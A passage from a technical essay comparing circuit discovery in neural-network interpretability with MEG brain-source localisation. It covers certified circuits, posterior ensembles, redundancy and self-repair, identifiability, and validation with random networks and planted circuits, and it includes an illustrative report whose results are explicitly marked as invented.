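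CIRCUS's frequencies are not posterior probabilities. Parekh acknowledges this, but argues that Bayesian inference is unnecessary because the grid of thresholds is simple. That would be reasonable if the thresholds were the only source of uncertainty, but all the circuits come from one attribution graph of one prompt, so the frequencies cannot reflect errors in the graph or explanations it omits.

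The three classes would also mislead an analyst who applied them to a posterior ensemble. If three interchangeable paths each appeared in 37% of the circuits, CIRCUS's rule would label all three as noise, even though every working circuit needs one of them.

### Certified Circuits

Other researchers vary the data, and can prove something about the result. The method in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) works with any discovery algorithm:

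1. Delete each example from the data set at random with a fixed probability, and run the algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component (a neuron or an edge) appears in the circuit.
3. Certify a component as "in" if a statistical test shows that its inclusion rate exceeds a threshold τ, such as 90%. Certify it as "out" if the test shows the same for its exclusion rate. Otherwise abstain, which leaves it out of the circuit.

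The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r examples in the data set, and let *d* be the probability of deleting any one example. With probability *d*ʳ, the random deletion removes all r of the changed examples, and the algorithm then sees exactly what it would have seen before the change. The change can therefore alter a component's inclusion rate by at most 1 − *d*ʳ. A component that started above τ stays above 50% as long as

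τ − (1 − *d*ʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r gives the number of changes the certificate covers:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log *d*, rounded down

With τ = 0.90 and *d* = 0.95, r is 9. Nine additions, removals or replacements can lower a component's inclusion rate by at most 37 percentage points, so a rate above 90% stays above 53%. The statistical test limits the chance of any wrong certificate to 0.1%.

Anani and colleagues prove that a certified component would still win a majority vote after such changes. This is weaker than their statement that the certified circuit itself stays the same. For example, an edge's inclusion rate could fall from 92% to 60% on the altered data, and the method would then abstain and leave the edge out.

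The guarantee also concerns only the algorithm's output. An algorithm that returned the same arbitrary edges for every data set would get a perfect certificate. ACDC, for example, would always delete the same one of two sufficient paths, and the method would certify that path as outside the circuit. If the choice of path depends on sampling noise, each may appear in about half of the runs, and the method will abstain on both.

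In GPT-2 small, the researchers combined the method with EAP-IG and compared the circuits at their highest accuracy:

| Task | Share of edges, EAP-IG alone | Share of edges, certified | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 30% | 12.9% | 58% |
| The same task with harder prompts | 20% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Greater-than | 4% | 1.0% | 75% |

All six circuits were 100% accurate on new prompts of the same kind. When the researchers added distracting clauses to the harder prompts, the certified circuit was 91% accurate and the ordinary one 85%. For each task they reported the best of nine combinations of τ and deletion rate, which favours the certified circuits somewhat.

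The certificates for the last two tasks cover 42 and 50 changes, but they come from runs with a 99% deletion rate on only 100 prompts. Each run therefore had one prompt on average, and if prompts were deleted independently, 37% of runs would have none. An edge could then exceed a 90% threshold only if the algorithm also selected it in runs with no prompts. The certificate for ordinary indirect object identification covers nine changes and is more informative because its runs had about five prompts each.

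In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits were 94% accurate on a set of difficult photographs, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on the crocodile images. A circuit that scores far above the full network also does not reproduce the network's behaviour. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certification changed the highest accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

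On ResNet-101, a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs was more accurate than a single run, but the certified circuits were more accurate still. Some of the benefit therefore came from leaving out neurons with divided votes. An equally strict threshold would be harmful where votes are divided between interchangeable parts.

### Comparing recurrence with the prior

As in MEG, a feature can be common in the posterior because it was common in the prior. For instance, a prior that allows only connected circuits makes edges into the output more frequent, because every path must end with one. The analyst can check for this by counting the same features in draws from the sampler with β set to 0, a run that also serves as a convergence check.

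For the two-path example, the prior probabilities are easy to calculate:

| Statement | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A is in the circuit | 9% | 52% |
| A or B is in the circuit | 17% | 100% |
| A and B are both in the circuit | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Both are in the circuit, if at least one is | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The data strongly support "A or B". The last row shows that the apparent, roughly sixfold increase in the probability of "A and B" occurs only because the data rule out the empty circuit.

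This comparison matters most for joint statements about many edges, because they can be probable before any data are seen. If each edge has a prior probability of 3.56%, the statement "at least one of these 20 edges is in the circuit" has a prior probability of 52%. Barbieri and colleagues identify the same weakness in regression priors that give every variable a fixed inclusion probability. The more copies a variable has, the more probable it is that at least one is included. They found that treating the inclusion probability as unknown handles copies better. In circuit discovery, however, this would favour very large circuits.

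### Features that recur as functions

Circuits may also share a function without sharing the edges that perform it. For example, the statement "some head detects the repeated name" is true of every circuit that uses a suitable head, so its probability is the sum of those circuits' probabilities. That sum can be close to 1 even if no single edge has a probability above 10%.

Nervous systems provide a precedent. *Variability in cardiac electrophysiology* reports that one research group built over 20 million versions of a three-neuron network and found that very different connection strengths and conductances could produce similar activity. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes the same pattern in real crabs. A group of neurons that controls part of the stomach keeps its three-part rhythm from 7°C to 23°C in virtually all the animals,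 although their conductances differ two- to sixfold.

At higher temperatures, the rhythm breaks down differently in each crab. Circuits that seem to perform the same function may likewise differ under an intervention that nobody has tried. A functional feature therefore needs a test that the analyst can run on every circuit in the ensemble. For example, the analyst could replace the signal that a name has been repeated and check whether the circuit still ranks the right name higher. The report would give the share of circuits whose answer changes, along with the same share for circuits drawn from the prior.

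Marder also warns against pooling distinct groups. If half of the people in a brain-imaging study activate one area and half activate another, the average shows two active areas, a pattern nobody in the study has. Functional features can hide such differences if they are defined too broadly. For example, "the circuit moves information from the names to the output" would be true of almost any working circuit and would not help explain how the network chooses between the names.

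### An illustrative report

The following example shows what a report on one behaviour might contain. **All the results in it are invented.**

Which edges let GPT-2 small choose the right name in indirect object identification when that name comes first? The data are 1,000 prompts. The ablation replaces signals with those from corrupted prompts, and the error is the KL divergence from the network's full output.

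**Model.** Each edge has a prior probability of 0.15%, which gives about 49 edges on average, and βn is 230.

The sampled circuits have an average error of 0.02, compared with 2.1 for the empty circuit, and 95% of them have 65 to 93 edges, compared with 35 to 63 under the prior. A typical sampled circuit includes about 49 irrelevant edges.

**Recurring features.**

| Statement | Prior | Posterior |
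|---|---|---|
| The edge from head P to the output is in the circuit | 0.15% | 98% |
| The edge from head Q to head R is in the circuit | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| All three edges of route A are in the circuit | under 0.01% | 63% |
| All three edges of route B are in the circuit | under 0.01% | 33% |
| Route A or route B is complete | under 0.01% | 96% |
| Both routes are complete | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
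| The circuit fails when the repeated-name signal is replaced | under 1% | 94% |

Most of the draws fall into two clusters. Circuits with route A make up 63% of the draws and have an average error of 0.020. Those with route B make up 33% and have an average error of 0.023. The other 4% form no clear group. The report includes one complete circuit from each cluster.

**Consensus.** Thirty edges have inclusion probabilities above 50%, including those of route A. Run alone as a circuit, they have an error of 0.021.

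Halving βn lowers the probability of route A to 56%, and doubling it raises the probability to 75%. The probability of "route A or route B" stays above 90% in both cases.

The circuit very probably needs one of the two routes, and route A fits slightly better. The low probability of both routes together is not evidence that the network uses only one, because the prior makes three additional edges extremely improbable and no query tested whether the second route takes over when the first is ablated.

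## Where the comparison with MEG fails

In the invented report, route A had a posterior probability of 63%. In an MEG analysis, a 63% probability of activity in a patch of cortex would be how confident the analyst should be that current flowed there, given the model and the readings. Current either flowed there or did not, but there may be no such fact about which route is the correct circuit. The network may contain both routes, or the better route may depend on what the analyst wants the circuit to predict.

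### What researchers can measure

Researchers use MEG to estimate real currents in the brain from a few hundred sensors outside the head, which miss most of those currents. If they could record the current at every point in the brain, they would have no inverse problem to solve.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers with a copy of the network know every weight in advance, observe activations exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene anywhere in the network. A physicist with comparable access would know all the fundamental particles and forces and could manipulate each atom. Even so, someone could know every weight and activation in GPT-2 small without knowing how it chooses "Mary".

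The comparison with MEG rests on five premises, which hold for circuits only in part or not at all:

| Premise | MEG | Circuits, with full access |
|---|---|---|
| There is one hidden fact to recover | True: certain currents flowed | Uncertain: a circuit is a simplified description, and several may be adequate |
| The measurements miss most of the system | True | False |
| The measurements are noisy | True | False, apart from rounding |
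| Measuring leaves the system as it was | True | True of reading activations, false of ablation |
| Only one candidate can be right | True: one pattern of current rules out the others | False if several circuits can each do the task |

### Hadamard's three conditions

A well-posed problem has a solution, has only one, and has one that changes little when the data change little.

An exact solution always exists for circuits, because the full network reproduces itself. Whether a small circuit is also a solution depends on how much error the analyst accepts. Wang and colleagues' circuit, which achieves 87% of the network's performance, is a solution if the target is 80% but not if it is 90%. In MEG, some current produced the field, so if no pattern of current fits the readings, something must be wrong with the model. If no small circuit fits, however, the behaviour may have no small explanation.

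A network can have many circuits and interpretations that pass the tests, even when everything inside it can be measured. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. When they trained more networks and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The ambiguity arises because the tests accept any circuit with the right outputs and any interpretation consistent with its activations. Missing measurements can't explain it, since the researchers could read everything in these networks.

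The form of explanation also matters. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, unless circuits must be minimal, anyone can produce new ones by adding a variable that does not affect the output, or by expressing an intermediate result in different coordinates and adjusting the functions to match.

If two circuits make different predictions about some intervention, the analyst can carry it out to test them, whereas an MEG researcher who adds sensors outside the head will never detect a current that produces no field there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that when at least one candidate answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of exact solutions but never enlarge it. However, adding requirements to make a circuit unique also makes it less likely that a small one exists. A circuit that had to predict the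 result of every possible intervention would need every edge that ever makes a difference, which might be most of the network.

The third condition, stability, also fails, though for different reasons than in MEG. Network activations have no measurement noise, so Latz's proof that noise alone makes a problem ill-posed does not apply. Yet Anani and colleagues note that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. This happens partly because of sampling noise and partly because each edge must be either in the circuit or out of it.

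Suppose two circuits share no edges and have errors of 0.0200 and 0.0201, and a slightly different set of prompts swaps these errors. The best circuit is now completely different, although each error has changed by only 0.0001. With equal priors and βn = 230, the posterior probability of the first circuit would only fall from 50.6% to 49.4%. A posterior is therefore a more stable summary than a single best circuit, even if its probabilities do not mean what they mean in MEG.

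### Underspecification and overdetermination

Suppose an analyst ablates heads P and Q together and the network stops giving the right name. This could happen if the network uses only P, if it uses only Q, or if either head alone is enough.

If the network uses only P, the ambiguity is a case of underspecification, meaning that several explanations are consistent with the results of the queries so far. Giving P and Q a probability of 0.5 each then fairly represents our ignorance. Ablating P alone would resolve the ambiguity.

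If either head is enough, the behaviour is overdetermined. "P is sufficient" and "Q is sufficient" are both true, so an analyst who knew the facts would give each a probability of 1. The analyst gets probabilities of 0.5 only by asking which of the two is the circuit. In the two-path example, the posterior settled at 47.6% each for {A} and {B}. The network has both paths, but a reader would naturally take these figures to mean that nobody yet knows which one it has.

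With underspecification, the sampled circuits are rival hypotheses, and most should disappear as evidence accumulates. With overdetermination, the ensemble is closer to a list of routes that coexist in the network. How often each route appears may reflect only the prior, so it would be more informative to report whether each route is sufficient and how much it contributes when nothing is ablated.

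*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends different remedies for the two problems. For underspecification, it suggests restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, and for overdetermination, asking richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. A restriction can produce a single answer even if that answer is wrong, so the analyst needs an independent reason for the restriction. In the two-path network, richer questions leave {A, B} as the only circuit that fits. But the network is still redundant, and a posterior probability of 100% for {A, B} does not show whether the network needs both paths or can work with either one.

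The direction of patching can determine whether an experiment finds redundant components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a known asymmetry. When several components are each sufficient, corrupting them one at a time in a clean run reveals only the output component, while restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run reveals them all. When every component is necessary, the reverse is true.

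### When contributions add up

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates overdetermination with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If a rock counts as a cause only when the bottle would have survived without it, neither rock caused the damage. Ablating one component at a time applies the same test to a network, so it can miss both components of a redundant pair.

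Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination of this kind in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study from the same year in which several circuits in Llama-2 7B wrote the answer at the same time. This shows that the circuits were active in parallel, but their effects could still add up.

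Whether we call a case overdetermined can depend on what we measure. Suppose two heads each add 2 points to the logit difference and nothing else affects it, so the full difference is 4 and ablating either head leaves 2. If the analyst only checks which name the network prefers, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the analyst measures the logit difference, each head accounts for half of it and there is no redundancy. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) makes the related point that the philosophical definition of overdetermination depends on a prior theory of what counts as a cause.

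### Backup heads and self-repair

In a variant of the example, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, which Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller argues that the best-known redundancy in language models is a case of it.

Wang and colleagues discovered this redundancy in 2022. When they ablated name mover heads, other heads took over, which they called backup name movers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers. After they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

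Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next word with how far that score falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. In some cases, the score rose after the ablation.

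Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If it enlarges the rest by 2% and the correct word has a score of 15, the score rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair, so a behaviour that persists after an ablation does not prove that the model has a second route to it.

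Backups can be hard to find in an intact network. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. When they also ablated the eight known backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. They proved that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head in every measurement of a single component in the intact network.

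Their method therefore measures the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, no better than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

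Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They had four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how later components responded. Over the natural range of the signal, most followed a straight line:

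contribution = constant + slope × strength of the signal

The signal's strength is 1 in the intact network, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose a component has a constant of 0.2 and a slope of −0.5. It contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 in the intact network, which counts against the right answer, and +0.2 once the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like a backup switching on.

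Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted the rule, all with negative slopes, but the rule does not explain the other three. It is unclear how general the rule is, because the main evidence comes from a single task and the researchers had selected components that visibly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

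On either account, a component's behavior after an ablation is a poor guide to its normal behavior. MEG has no equivalent problem, because the sensors do not change the currents. A faithfulness test ablates nearly the whole network, so a circuit may pass by relying on components that are idle, or even unhelpful, when the network is intact. A circuit built on backup heads is right if the question is which heads could produce "Mary" but wrong if the question is which heads produced it in a normal run, so a single inclusion probability cannot answer both questions.

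Chen and colleagues argue that their nearly separate circuits differ from backups because they are active in normal operation. Their evidence does not show this, because the network could no longer do the task when they removed either circuit. For now, the pair is better evidence of underspecification, where different circuits pass the same test, than of two complete mechanisms in the network.

### When every candidate is an approximation

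Bayes' rule normally assumes that one of the candidates is true. But a circuit with 3% of the edges almost never computes exactly what the full network computes, so we know before seeing any data that every small circuit is strictly false. So a posterior probability of 63% cannot be the probability that a circuit is the true one.

MEG models are approximations too. A dipole, for example, stands in for a patch of active cortex. But the patch has a real location, and the distance between it and the dipole is a natural measure of the error. For circuits, there may be no single measure of closeness. Take two invented circuits and two kinds of query:

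| | Error in matching normal outputs | Error in predicting interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Circuit 2 has the lower average error (0.075 against 0.16) if both kinds of query count equally, but circuit 1 has the lower average error (0.034 against about 0.053) if 95% of the queries concern normal outputs. The ranking depends on what the analyst wants to predict, so more data would not show which circuit is closer to the truth.

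Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly endorse the maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given level of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

A probability still has a clear meaning if it is the probability that a candidate has the lowest average error over all prompts of a certain kind. Unless several candidates tie, exactly one has the lowest error, and more prompts reduce the uncertainty about which one it is. The weights in a posterior with fixed βn instead represent how strongly the analyst prefers one approximation to another, and would remain spread out even if the analyst knew every error exactly. Even the best candidate may be a poor explanation, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls misspecification and treats separately from non-identifiability.

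### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers think that a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this realist view, arguing that a network's internal computations already form an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They consider an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so producing the same outputs is not enough. This would rule out a circuit that outputs the right name using a method the intact network does not use.

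But checking intermediate steps does not guarantee a single answer. For the XOR network with 85 perfect circuits, Méloux and colleagues also tested two algorithms by swapping internal values. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways of assigning their steps to its neurons. A realist could reply that some of these assignments are harmless, for instance because a later layer copies an earlier value, but that would not explain why two different algorithms passed.

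*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that identifiability matters most to realists, because anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. The paper does not require them to give up realism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves concede that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it. Their position therefore allows more than one good description, as long as each matches what the network does.

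Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed the behaviour and the type of explanation and still found incompatible answers. This conflict remains even if, as pluralists hold, explanations that serve different purposes can coexist, such as an account of which heads matter and an account of the algorithm they carry out.

Pragmatists go further and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over a method whose interventions may work by activating normally dormant pathways. Critics said the resulting explanations could misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered, in part, that the explanations still allowed prediction and control. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer a model.

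Usefulness is hard to establish because two circuits that agree on every test so far can disagree on new prompts or interventions. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics coexist despite describing different underlying entities. Those formulations make identical predictions, so a physicist can safely use either. For most pairs of circuits, researchers have not shown such an equivalence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that an explanation can look useful on a benchmark and still be a false discovery if nobody has compared it with a suitable control.

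Some uses also need more agreement than others. Mahale is concerned with explanations filed with regulators. If two competent analysts could file different circuits for the same model, the regulator needs to know, even if each circuit is useful to the analyst who found it.

Another response is to choose among candidate circuits by simplicity or other explanatory virtues, as scientists routinely do. This helps here, for example by removing idle components, which would otherwise allow endless variants of the same circuit.

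But simplicity often doesn't single out one circuit, as with {A} and {B} in the two-path network. Even when one circuit is smaller, Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. The smallest circuit may also misdescribe the network, as {A} does when it omits a path that exists. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also cites a proof that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable.

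Realists and pragmatists disagree less once the purpose of an explanation is fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes. But after the analyst chooses the queries, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, there is a fact about which explanations do best. If several tie, a realist can treat them as candidates the evidence has not yet ruled out, and a pragmatist can choose whichever is easiest to use.

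### Where circuit discovery is still ill-posed

Many studies lack full access to the network. The comparison with MEG is more accurate when researchers cannot make the measurements they need.

An analyst studying a rare behaviour or investigating a failure may have only a handful of prompts. In the earlier example of two edges with nearly equal effects, an analyst chooses the wrong edge 24% of the time with 100 prompts and 38% of the time with 20. A posterior or a bootstrap can express this uncertainty properly, because the average effect has a definite value that the analyst does not know.

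Users of many commercial models can send prompts and read the answers but cannot see activations or ablate anything. This is the closest parallel to MEG, since there is a definite process that they cannot observe. They can rule out some algorithms by choosing prompts carefully. For example, a model that always copies the first name will fail when the correct name comes second. But if two algorithms give the same output for every prompt, these users cannot tell them apart, just as no sensor outside the head can detect certain currents.

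Researchers can carry out any intervention on a network, but there are too many to carry out all of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and 2¹⁴⁴ sets in total. Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this work by requiring only two measurements per candidate, but the analyst must already know the primary heads. Mueller points out that when redundant components are all active at once, the search has no such starting point. When exact ablations would take too much compute, researchers have to approximate them with gradients, which adds errors.

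In many recent circuits, as in CIRCUS, the nodes are features from an auxiliary model. One such model, the sparse autoencoder, approximates the network's activations as a combination of a few learned patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this assumes features are sparse and combine linearly. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, the circuit describes the auxiliary model more directly than it describes the network. If using the reconstructed activations changes the logit difference by 0.3, an edge with an apparent effect of 0.05 might exist only in the auxiliary model.

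This resembles the lead-field errors that López and colleagues handled by averaging over possible head positions. An interpretability researcher could similarly train several substitute models and look for conclusions that hold in all of them. But the head had one true position, while a network may have no single true set of features for the substitutes to approximate. However, the researcher can run the original network alongside the substitute and measure the reconstruction error exactly on any prompt, which nobody can do for the lead field of a living brain.

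## Testing an ensemble with interventions and controls

A sampler can converge to a posterior that describes the network badly if the prior, error measure or type of ablation was poorly chosen. Detecting this requires evidence that wasn't used to build the ensemble. Several tests could provide it, but nobody appears to have applied them to a posterior over circuits. The results of these tests so far come from single circuits, other interpretability methods and MEG.

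### Networks with nothing to find

The simplest control is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights, which never learned the behaviour. If the method finds an equally convincing mechanism in them, its result for the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The analyst chooses one number that measures how well an explanation fits, calculates it for the trained network and for B random ones, and computes

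p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network's explanation fits no better than a random network's would, p falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, however small B is. A small B only limits how low p can go. If no random network scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

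The paper applied the test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random networks. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks. Probes can work on random networks because the words themselves already carry much of this information, and it survives a pass through random layers.

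A third experiment used probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the vectors entering the first layer explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. The test can therefore detect real learning as well as reject false discoveries.

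These experiments did not involve circuits, although the paper cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations even when the weights were random. A random network probably gives similar probabilities whatever the prompt, so an empty circuit may match its output almost exactly. If circuits were judged by error alone, the random networks might then look better explained than the trained one. It makes more sense to measure how much the sampled circuits improve on the empty circuit, or how many edges have a posterior inclusion probability well above their prior one.

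The test also works better for a single summary of the ensemble than for each edge separately. With 3,000 candidate edges and a threshold of 0.05, about 150 irrelevant edges would pass by chance. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of edges, and reaching a p-value that low would take about 60,000 random networks. Sampling circuits from 3,000 edges would take 33 hours by the earlier estimate, so even 20 random networks would occupy one processor for about four weeks.

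Random weights are also a weak control. The paper lists stricter ones, such as randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the network. Each tests something different. Randomising everything except the input vectors, for example, shows whether a result depends on anything beyond those vectors.

### Networks with a known circuit

An analyst can use a random network to catch a false discovery, but checking whether a stated probability of 90% is right requires networks whose circuits are known in advance. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, and InterpBench provides semi-synthetic networks trained to follow a given mechanism. For each network, the analyst would sample from the posterior over circuits, form a 90% credible set, and count how often the set contains the known circuit.

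The posterior is overconfident if the share is well below 90%, perhaps because β is too large, and underconfident if the share is well above 90%. Ten networks would be too few to tell, because even with a true coverage of 90%, seven or fewer of the ten sets would contain the planted circuit about 7% of the time. With 100 networks, the measured share would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

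In large graphs, the analyst shouldn't expect exact matches, because nearly every sampled circuit includes some irrelevant edges. The analyst can instead check the inclusion probabilities. Of the edges with a stated probability near 90%, about 90% should belong to the planted circuit. Grouping the edges this way is important. If 50 of 32,491 edges belong to the circuit, a method that gives every edge a probability of 0.15% is right on average but doesn't distinguish the circuit's edges from the rest.

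The choice of test networks also matters because, as in MEG, stated probabilities are reliable only if the prior and the likelihood are right. The ten InterpBench circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* have between 72 and 587 edges, so a prior that expects about 50 edges could fail on them even if it suited the behaviours the analyst cares about.

A planted circuit may also not be the only valid one. In the two-path network, a designer might have intended path A, but {B} does the task equally well. The description of a planted circuit can be incomplete too. InterpBench lists the nodes that carry out its mechanism and, when testing a circuit, keeps all of those nodes' outputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that copying only the listed edges could omit signals the mechanism needs, so it kept all the outgoing edges of each node.

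In a pretrained network, a circuit can differ greatly from the expected one and still pass a faithfulness test. *CircuitKIT* compared six discovery algorithms on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. One found a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score under zero-ablation, but none of that circuit's top heads were in the published circuit. Another recovered 60% of the published heads and scored 0.88. A credible set that misses the planted circuit might therefore contain a good alternative, which the analyst can check with further interventions.

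### When the error measure prefers the worse circuit

Calibration can also fail because the error measure ranks circuits wrongly, in which case a better sampler would not help. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested this by comparing circuits of equal size. It edited known circuits at random, swapping out anywhere from one component to 75% of them, and scored each version by its KL divergence from the network on 100 prompts. It then measured how often each version matched the network's answer on 100 new prompts, while the rest of the network received signals from other prompts. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the lower divergence matches the network's answer less often.

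When the original score also used signals from other prompts, it misranked 4% to 8% of pairs of edited circuits on four tasks in pretrained models. Many of these errors were small. They may partly reflect the limited number of prompts, or the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. Zero-ablation did far worse on some tasks. On the greater-than task, it misranked 53% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher gave an acceptable answer 26 percentage points less often on average.

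The same problem occurred with planted circuits. In one InterpBench task, zero-ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited one, with an average loss of 61 points. A posterior built on that error would give the planted circuit very little probability.

The paper attributes such mistakes to the altered inputs that a circuit receives when the rest of the network is ablated. Restoring selected signals from the intact network reversed 96 of 100 misrankings. The researchers had picked those 100 cases, so the result shows that altered inputs can cause misrankings but not how often they do. The new-prompt test also ablates the rest of the network, so it cannot show that the better circuit is the one the intact network uses.

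### How researchers have checked MEG methods

MEG researchers can simulate currents at known places and check whether a method finds them. In *Brain activity mapping from MEG data via a hierarchical Bayesian algorithm* (2018), Calvetti, Pascarella and colleagues generated many random patches of activity in each brain region to avoid judging methods by a few convenient examples. They added noise with the correlations typical of a real brain and measured how much of the reconstructed activity fell in the right region. A benchmark for circuits could likewise include many planted circuits of each kind.

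Huseynov and colleagues used simulations to check whether stated probabilities were accurate, varying the noise, the head model and the number of active sources (from 1 to 100 among 1,284 possible locations). For each stated level, such as 90%, they calculated the share of locations where the credible region contained the true current. When few sources are active, this share depends almost entirely on inactive locations. A calibration test for circuits can similarly depend on edges that do not matter.

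Huseynov and colleagues found that neither of the two methods they tested was well calibrated, so they tried to correct the stated levels. For example, if a method's 80% regions contain the truth 90% of the time, an analyst who wants 90% coverage can use the 80% regions. They learned the correction from one set of simulations and applied it to others. It improved both methods, but the benefit varied with the conditions when the noise, the number of sources or the head model differed from the training simulations. A correction learned on small planted circuits might transfer poorly to a large language model for the same reason.

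Their study did not include SESAME, the sampler that returns several weighted solutions. Two other studies did, both using recordings from patients. *An in–vivo validation of ESI methods with focal sources* (Pascarella, Mikulan and colleagues, 2023) used electrodes that surgeons had implanted in seven people with epilepsy. A brief current between two neighbouring electrodes creates a source whose position is known to within millimetres. *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods* describes these recordings as the first open data set of its kind.

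The researchers compared ten methods on 61 stimulation sessions. The most accurate methods had an average error of 1.2 cm and the least accurate 2.5 cm. SESAME came second, and its results changed little across settings. The recordings were EEG, not MEG, and had unusually little noise. For the main comparison, the researchers chose the settings that gave the smallest error in each session, which is only possible when the true location is known. They measured the error of the strongest source only, and reported separately how many sources SESAME and similar methods estimated. Every recording had just one true source, so the comparison did not test how well the methods locate several sources active at once.

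In their results, the methods were usually more accurate when they agreed closely on a location, but sometimes they agreed and were all wrong. Circuit discovery methods could share an error in the same way when a circuit's recurrence across them is used as evidence.

Luria, Duran and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Automatic Localization of the Irritative Zone Through Magnetic Source Imaging*, tested SESAME on brief abnormal discharges between seizures, using real MEG recordings from 22 people with epilepsy. They compared SESAME, RAP-MUSIC (which also estimates dipoles) and a weighted version of minimum-norm estimation, all automatic methods, with dipoles that an expert had fitted by hand. SESAME and RAP-MUSIC generally placed the source in the same lobe as the expert did, and SESAME's locations were closer to the expert's than RAP-MUSIC's. The expert's locations were also estimates, so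 closeness to them doesn't show that a method was accurate.

Both studies measured distances, and neither checked whether SESAME's 90% regions contain the source 90% of the time. The stimulation experiments still have an advantage over planted circuits because the current flowed only between two particular electrodes, so an answer 3 cm away is wrong.

### Predicting new interventions

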